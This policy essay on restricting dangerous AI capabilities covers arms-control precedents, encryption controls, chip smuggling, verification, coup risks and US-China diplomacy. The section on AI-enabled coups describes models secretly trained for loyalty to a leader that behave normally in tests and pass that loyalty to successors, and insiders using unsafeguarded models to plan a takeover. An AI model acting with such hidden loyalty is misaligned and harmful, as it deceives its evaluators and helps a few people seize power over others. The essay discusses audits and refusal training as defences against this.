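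Choussat presents the essay as a quick attempt to test some ideas, and he doesn't support its claim that the cost of defence grows exponentially as threats multiply. But his case needs only one cheap weapon without a defence, and mirror bacteria could plausibly be one. A commenter on the essay argues that a small group could never defeat the strongest states, because biological weapons are slow and drones can stop other drones. Even if that is true, such a group might still kill millions of people.

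Choussat's plan faces a harder problem, because a weapon that has no defence may also be impossible to keep people from getting. He and Toner both accept that the cost of a given capability falls. If the cost falls until anyone can afford the capability, *r* approaches zero, and denial achieves little however large *H* is. Choussat's plan works only if a central authority acts early and keeps control for as long as the danger lasts, while Toner's works only if defences are ready before control fails. Both conditions may be impossible to meet for a weapon like mirror bacteria, which strengthens the scientists' case for stopping work on mirror bacteria now.

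### Uranium, AI and the difficulty of narrow rules

Whether a narrow rule is feasible depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why states have managed to control some dual-use technologies but not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs close inspection, but if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

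| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections, or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons, recent drones and satellites: no treaty limits since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Their theory was strongly supported in 23 cases, moderately supported in one, and neither supported nor contradicted in five. The evidence is limited because they classified the cases themselves and because power and politics also affect whether states sign treaties, but the cases in which a technology changed category are persuasive. In 1964, for example, a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets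 and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limits.

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at such a plant learns little about the country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no wider security risk, and West Germany later accepted inspections.

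Klyman and Piliero (2024) seem to disagree in *AI and the A-bomb*, because they see a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear programmes. They are thinking of countries that buy reactor fuel from abroad and agree not to enrich uranium. Those programmes are easy to recognise as civilian, whereas a programme with its own enrichment plant is much harder to judge. Suppliers can therefore make civilian and military programmes easier to tell apart by selling fuel but not enrichment plants.

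Vaynman and Volpe expect military uses of AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology to be deeply integrated into both sectors, which is the worst combination for arms control. Their study did not test this, because it covered weapons and left out technologies that only improve them. But the forecast is plausible, because inspectors would have to see many military and commercial secrets to recognise military AI.

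This combination makes both kinds of restriction difficult. Low distinguishability makes narrow rules hard to enforce, because officials cannot tell whom to deny. Broad rules are disruptive when integration is high, because nearly everyone they deny has a legitimate use. For uranium, only low distinguishability is a serious problem, and inspections can manage it. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

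In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), then at OpenAI, looks for a better way to separate military from civilian AI. He examines how distinguishable the two are in a model's inputs, its abilities, the products built on it and the way people use them, and finds ambiguity at every stage. A model for medical diagnosis might help treat soldiers on a battlefield, and one that plans commercial deliveries might supply an army. He considers computing power the most promising input to monitor, but counting chips shows a programme's size better than its purpose.

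Narrower categories of AI may be easier to control than AI as a whole. Chemicals are essential to the civilian economy and hard to distinguish from weapons, yet states accepted intrusive inspections, partly because chemical weapons had only a minor place in their armed forces. An agreement limited to models specialised in pathogens would resemble that case more than an agreement covering every large model would. A developer can also identify harmful requests on its own servers without letting a foreign government inspect the servers.

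Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Klyman and Piliero give the example of the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the number of ships. Rules on behaviour avoid having to inspect a rival's systems, but others can respond only after a violation, which would be too late in the case of a pathogen that could kill millions.

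### The controls on encryption

The United States once tried to restrict encryption, a dual-use form of software that scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Governments had a near-monopoly on the strongest methods until academic researchers published new ones in the 1970s. American law still treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

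The export version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by one of these keys by trying possible values for eight days on about 120 ordinary workstations. Americans could use the same browser with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so attacking those keys the same way would have been hopeless.

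Strong encryption spread anyway. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Because the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail products of any strength after a review, but kept the restriction for a few countries it accused of sponsoring terrorism.

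The controls failed the test above. *r* was small and shrinking, because a determined criminal could download PGP or buy a foreign product. *B* was large, because weak keys exposed ordinary users' messages and payments, and the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, which programmers had never removed. The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products, which helped intelligence agencies somewhat, but they burdened ordinary users more than people with serious secrets to hide.

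This history supports narrow restrictions on software that people can copy easily, but it is weaker evidence about whether a government should try to restrict a weapon. Encryption mainly protects people, so its spread was on balance a benefit. If the published programs had instead let anyone break into a bank, the failure to contain them would have been a disaster, and officials would have been right to try harder. Frontier AI also differs from encryption because developing it requires vast numbers of chips, which, unlike software, can't be sent over the internet.

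### Smuggled chips

Even physical goods get past restrictions. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, some through Southeast Asia and others through universities that acquire them. Universities are a hard case for both broad and narrow rules, because barring all of them would hurt harmless researchers, while allowing them access requires establishing who will really use the chips.

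Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers move. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That median would represent about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 percent. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, although countries also record trade differently.

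Tighter controls make smuggling more profitable. According to Epoch AI, CNAS thought the volume of smuggling was relatively low in late 2023 but expected it to grow, and investigative reporters found widespread smuggling the following year. Enforcement has increased too. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of chip technology to China. The largest penalty was $252 million for Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary. If the penalty is twice the shipment's value, a seller with a one in ten chance of punishment would expect to lose 20 percent of that value, and might still profit if the buyer paid enough extra. Prison sentences can deter smugglers when fines do not.

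These leaks weaken controls on small groups more than controls on a great power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, roughly an eighth of the world's total. Most of it comes from domestic companies and remote access to foreign data centres, so smuggling helps China but does not make up for the controls. A cult would need far fewer chips, and 140,000 smuggled chips would be enough for 8,750 clusters of 16. Toner likewise concludes that chip controls can limit who builds a world-class data centre but cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

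### Finding hidden programmes

Inspectors enforcing a restriction on states also have to catch those that cheat, and they have missed large programmes before. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared nuclear sites while it pursued a nuclear weapon elsewhere. Inspectors discovered the full extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, governments drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

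Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies for hiding a state's weapons programme and technologies for detecting it. They give hiding a starting score of 20 and detection 50, to represent detection's current advantage. If the hiding score grew by 20 percent a year and the detection score stayed the same, hiding would catch up in about five years. The scores are illustrative, but the concern is realistic because companies improve general-purpose AI continuously for commercial reasons, whereas detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis such as the one in Iraq. AI may also improve detection by searching satellite images and trade records.

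AI programmes are harder to find than nuclear ones because they leave fewer physical traces. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Eight H100s at full speed could run a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in about a day and a half. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

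Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce restrictions on AI research. They include the interviews and auditors in the draft superintelligence treaty, as well as rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants and automated code reviews. How practical these measures are depends partly on how many people inspectors would have to watch. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier research, which is few enough to interview but so many that monitoring them would be a serious intrusion. If AI systems take over the research, inspectors will have to look for software that anyone with the files can copy.

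A broad ban could still make secret projects easier to detect by slowing them down. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its present level. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding a secret project each year. A project that takes one year has an 80 percent chance of finishing undetected. If the ban leaves it with so few researchers and chips that it takes ten years, that chance falls to about 11 percent. But if AI does most of the work and the project takes only six months, the chance rises to about 89 percent, and inspectors would need a much faster way to find it.

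## What constrains the actors who remain exempt

A rule that bars only some actors lets others hold the capability lawfully, and inspections for hidden programmes do not restrain those exempt actors. Under most proposals for AI, they would be the American and Chinese governments and a few large companies. Everyone else would have to rely on the exempt actors' goodwill, their laws and any promises they have made.

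### A monopoly of two governments

Choussat proposes that the United States and China stop everyone else from acquiring weapons against which there is no defence. His plan assumes that the two governments take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence. He accepts that this would leave the rest of humanity subject to the whims of two governments, but argues in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* that the result would probably be tolerable.

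People could still use AI after a central authority removed its dangerous functions. A medical research system, for example, could develop drugs but would not help with pathogens. Choussat also thinks that if machines supply nearly all labour, a few leaders with a slight concern for others could keep everyone comfortable while giving up little themselves. More ruthless leaders could not push the generous ones aside, because the generous ones would hold devastating weapons too. He compares the generous leaders to North Korea, which the United States does not attack despite having far stronger conventional forces. He would still prefer to guarantee everyone's political rights from the start.

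The claim about cost is plausible if AI makes the world rich enough. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. If AI multiplied that by 100, about 6 percent of the total would be enough to give each of 8 billion people $85,000 a year. That is about the average American's share of output today. But this shows only that leaders could afford to be generous. Rulers who live off oil revenue already need little from their people, and some treat them much better than others do. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits, though limited political rights. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family grew rich while most of the population stayed poor.

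The comparison with North Korea is weaker because its bomb protects the government and has done nothing for the country's people. To protect outsiders, a generous leader would have to threaten a catastrophe on behalf of strangers, and colleagues might not believe the threat. De Gaulle similarly doubted American promises to defend Paris. Carrying out the threat could also kill many of the people it was meant to protect.

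The commenter who disputes Choussat's view of small groups also objects to this part of his essay, arguing that people want both to help others and to have power over them, and that many want power much more. On the commenter's account, the powerful exploited the masses while it was safe, and stopped when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. Being economically useful did not protect anyone, since a slave in a diamond mine is useful too. The commenter concludes that ordinary people need some threat of their own, so cheap weapons that cannot be defended against are a good thing.

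The historical record only partly supports this. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Peaceful movements tend to win when workers, officials and soldiers stop cooperating, so people's leverage seems to come largely from the fact that rulers need them, and a ruler with machine workers and soldiers would not. The commenter is therefore right to fear Choussat's monopoly, but arming everyone is a poor remedy. A peasant could aim a gun at one knight, whereas a pathogen would kill the tyrant's subjects along with the tyrant, and if everyone had access to one, Aum Shinrikyo could have used it too.

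### Seizing power from inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to take over a state without much human cooperation. If obedient machines replaced soldiers, the group would no longer risk having its orders refused, a point Aschenbrenner and Amodei also discuss. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

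A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If it needs 50 officers and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, it has about an 8 percent chance of staying secret. With three plotters and obedient machines, the chance is about 86 percent.

Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. The most visible danger is that such a leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

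A leader who controls an AI model's training could also make the model secretly loyal to them while it behaves normally in tests. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on, eventually to systems that an army depends on.

The danger that non-proliferation increases most is exclusive access. If one project gets far ahead and a few insiders can use its best model without safeguards, they could run a vast number of copies to plan a takeover, break into military networks and design new weapons. The police, courts and legislature would have weaker systems or none. A rule that bars everyone else from such models would exclude the people best placed to notice what the insiders are doing.

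Nobody has attempted any of this, and it would take AI far better than people at planning, hacking and fighting. But governments are already moving some military work to machines. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Such a command would not necessarily make a coup likely, but fewer people would have to agree to one if machines did more of the fighting.

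Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power, and to have independent teams test whether they do. They also want auditors to search the models, their training data and the code used to train them for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough that even senior executives cannot use a model without its safeguards. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should also build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid merging AI development into one national project unless doing so reduces other risks.

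They also propose giving several independent bodies access to the most capable models, which conflicts with the case for having few holders. Letting these bodies use a model on its developer's servers, without receiving the weights, would partly resolve the conflict. A legislature's investigators or a court's experts could then check on the insiders without adding another copy for thieves to steal. But the developer could cut them off, so the law would have to protect their access.

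A developer that builds a model to refuse illegal orders must also decide in advance whose interpretation of the law the model should follow, because in a coup the president and the courts might disagree. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about another question, whether a supplier may set limits beyond those in the law. Congress could settle some of these questions. Frudd mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military, but Congress has not passed them.

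### The Manhattan Trap

Foreign rivals have more reason to worry that an exempt government will soon become unbeatable than that it will stop being democratic. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) calls the resulting danger the Manhattan Trap, after the project that built the first atomic bombs. It argues that the case for racing assumes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption implies the race will fail.

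If China's planners share that assumption, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's existence. They might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres rather than accept permanent subordination. Secrecy would not help much, because rivals can monitor electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. If the United States avoided an attack, it would still have to learn to control the system while hurrying to finish it. If it succeeded, the people in charge of the system would have more power than Congress, the courts and the army. The race could therefore end American democracy, even though its purpose was to protect that democracy from China.

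AI Frontiers describes the two countries' position as a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better to race whatever the other does. The table shows illustrative values of each outcome for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 6 | 2 |

If *c* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*c* and racing is worth 6*c* + 2(1 − *c*). Holding back is better when *c* is above one third. If a race would be nearly as bad for both sides as losing it, worth 0.5 instead of 2, holding back is better when *c* is above one ninth. AI Frontiers is therefore right that a more dangerous race lets both sides tolerate less reliable inspections. But if a country values racing alone at 12 instead of 6, racing is better at every value of *c*, so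 the country would race even if inspections were perfect.

American leaders talk as if the higher figure were correct. Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States must stay ahead.

AI Frontiers also expects a superintelligence project to be easy to recognise because it would need enormous dedicated infrastructure. This is doubtful because companies already build enormous data centres for commercial models.

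China's response to exclusion has been milder than the Manhattan Trap predicts. On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but days later Xi Jinping greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen. China has bargained and built up its own chip industry. But its leaders have not yet had to decide how to respond to a rival on the verge of a decisive weapon, so their patience over chips is weak evidence of what they would do then.

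The timing of negotiations may also matter. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, describes American policymakers who want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate with China. He objects that strategic arms control has worked only between equals, or when the weaker side had concluded that it could not win. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an example of the second case, limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States and Britain each. Japan accepted, came to resent the ratio, and withdrew at the end of 1936. An unequal agreement on AI might be just as fragile, and the weaker party could become dangerous much sooner than Japan did.

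### The charge of nuclear apartheid

Countries with no hope of winning a race object that exclusion is unfair. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made the best-known statement of this objection in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published in *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. The five recognised nuclear powers said their weapons kept the peace through deterrence. Singh asked why the same weapons would be dangerous in India's hands, when India had nuclear-armed neighbours and no ally pledged to defend it. He said India would have preferred worldwide disarmament, but would not accept a permanent division between countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not.

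His argument shows that the nuclear powers' justification was inconsistent, but not that more nuclear states would be safe. Each additional one adds some risk, even if all are equally responsible. That risk is a reason to keep the number of holders small, but it doesn't explain why they should be the countries that acquired the weapons first.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson identified four reasons that Western officials and commentators usually gave for why poorer countries should not have nuclear weapons: that these countries cannot afford them, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and that their governments are too immature to be trusted. He argued that the established nuclear powers have many of the same faults. In 1961, for example, an American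 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding.

AI has already produced a similar contrast. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreigners, and in July an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Gusterson's argument implies that a supplier that cites carelessness or bad government to exclude others should apply the same test to itself. It does not imply that all governments are equally dangerous, and Way and Weeks's findings on personal dictatorships suggest that some are worse than others.

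### The disarmament bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered the excluded countries something in return for their restraint. It recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, as long as the member kept its promise not to build weapons, and committed members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All members, including the five that had tested a bomb before 1967, also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

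The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and China is enlarging its own. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons entirely, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The excluded countries once had some leverage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to run for only 25 years before its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, with no penalty if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Singh complained that this made the division between the nuclear powers and the excluded countries permanent.

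For AI, the equivalent of sharing peaceful technology would be guaranteed access to models for medicine, science and business. For instance, a vaccine laboratory in an excluded country could use a supervised pathogen model, and the supplier could not cut off access over a trade dispute. An equivalent of disarmament is harder to define. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a bomb, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights, and its hospitals may depend on the same model.

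More realistically, the exempt powers could promise to give up the weapons that AI helps to design, and to open their own laboratories to the inspections they want for everyone else. They could also let each restriction expire after a few years unless the excluded countries agreed to renew it. That would preserve the leverage that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members gave up in 1995, but it would let a few reckless governments end a restriction that was working. Allowing renewal by simple majority and requiring a two-thirds vote to end a restriction early would reduce that danger.

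So far, developing countries and middle powers have mostly asked for access. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China that called for helping developing countries build their own AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China presents it as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. A country that relies on it may become dependent on China instead of the United States.

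The closest thing to a demand for disarmament is the call by 163 states for talks on autonomous weapons, because a treaty on those weapons would also bind the United States and China if they joined. But these states did not promise to give up a capability in return, as countries did in the nuclear bargain.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his team when it tried to use them against the July attack, so the team defended itself with an open model from China. He considers control by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His company benefits when people use the open models it hosts, but the episode shows how a restriction can hinder a defender during an attack.

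American policy may be making foreign customers' access less secure. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, those companies' foreign customers will depend more on servers that Washington can order shut off.

### The White House accord

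The exempt actors have made some promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work and report to a committee of the company's board.

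The accord does not appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and two companies could pass very different tests. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the promises into law. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

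The accord covers weapons only indirectly. A company that keeps its promises should notice if a model can help someone make a pathogen, but nothing in the accord stops the Pentagon from using AI to design or direct weapons. Mahmood criticises the accord for leaving out autonomous weapons and drones, and for not regulating AI agents that could start cyberattacks. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the companies promise to prevent unintended hacking, though that promise doesn't cover deliberate attacks ordered by a government.

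The accord also does little to prevent a coup. Its four layers of control do not mention hidden loyalties, though its audits could look for them, since companies must monitor whether their models behave as intended. If a company's chief executive tried to misuse a model, the accord would rely on the company's own board to stop the attempt. It would offer no protection against a president who tried the same thing, because its promises bind only the companies.

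### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September 2026, in what China's Commerce Ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on the subject. Within days, the governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that the aims included sharing good ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control.

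Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides would advance this dialogue there. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that people should always be involved in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

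Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but clearer understanding in November 2024. According to the White House's account of their meeting, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen version would extend the principle to other weapons, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which actions count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Without those details, an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy the rule.

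The understanding also concerns who decides to use a weapon, and leaves both countries free to develop any weapon they like. If a general approved the release of an AI-designed pathogen, a person would still have made the decision. Nor would the understanding prevent a coup, because the danger there is that a few people give the orders and the machines obey.

Dario Amodei proposed a more specific limit to the Security Council in September. He suggested that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify each other's promises. Verification would be the more valuable part, because the United States and China have already renounced biological weapons in a convention that has no inspectors.
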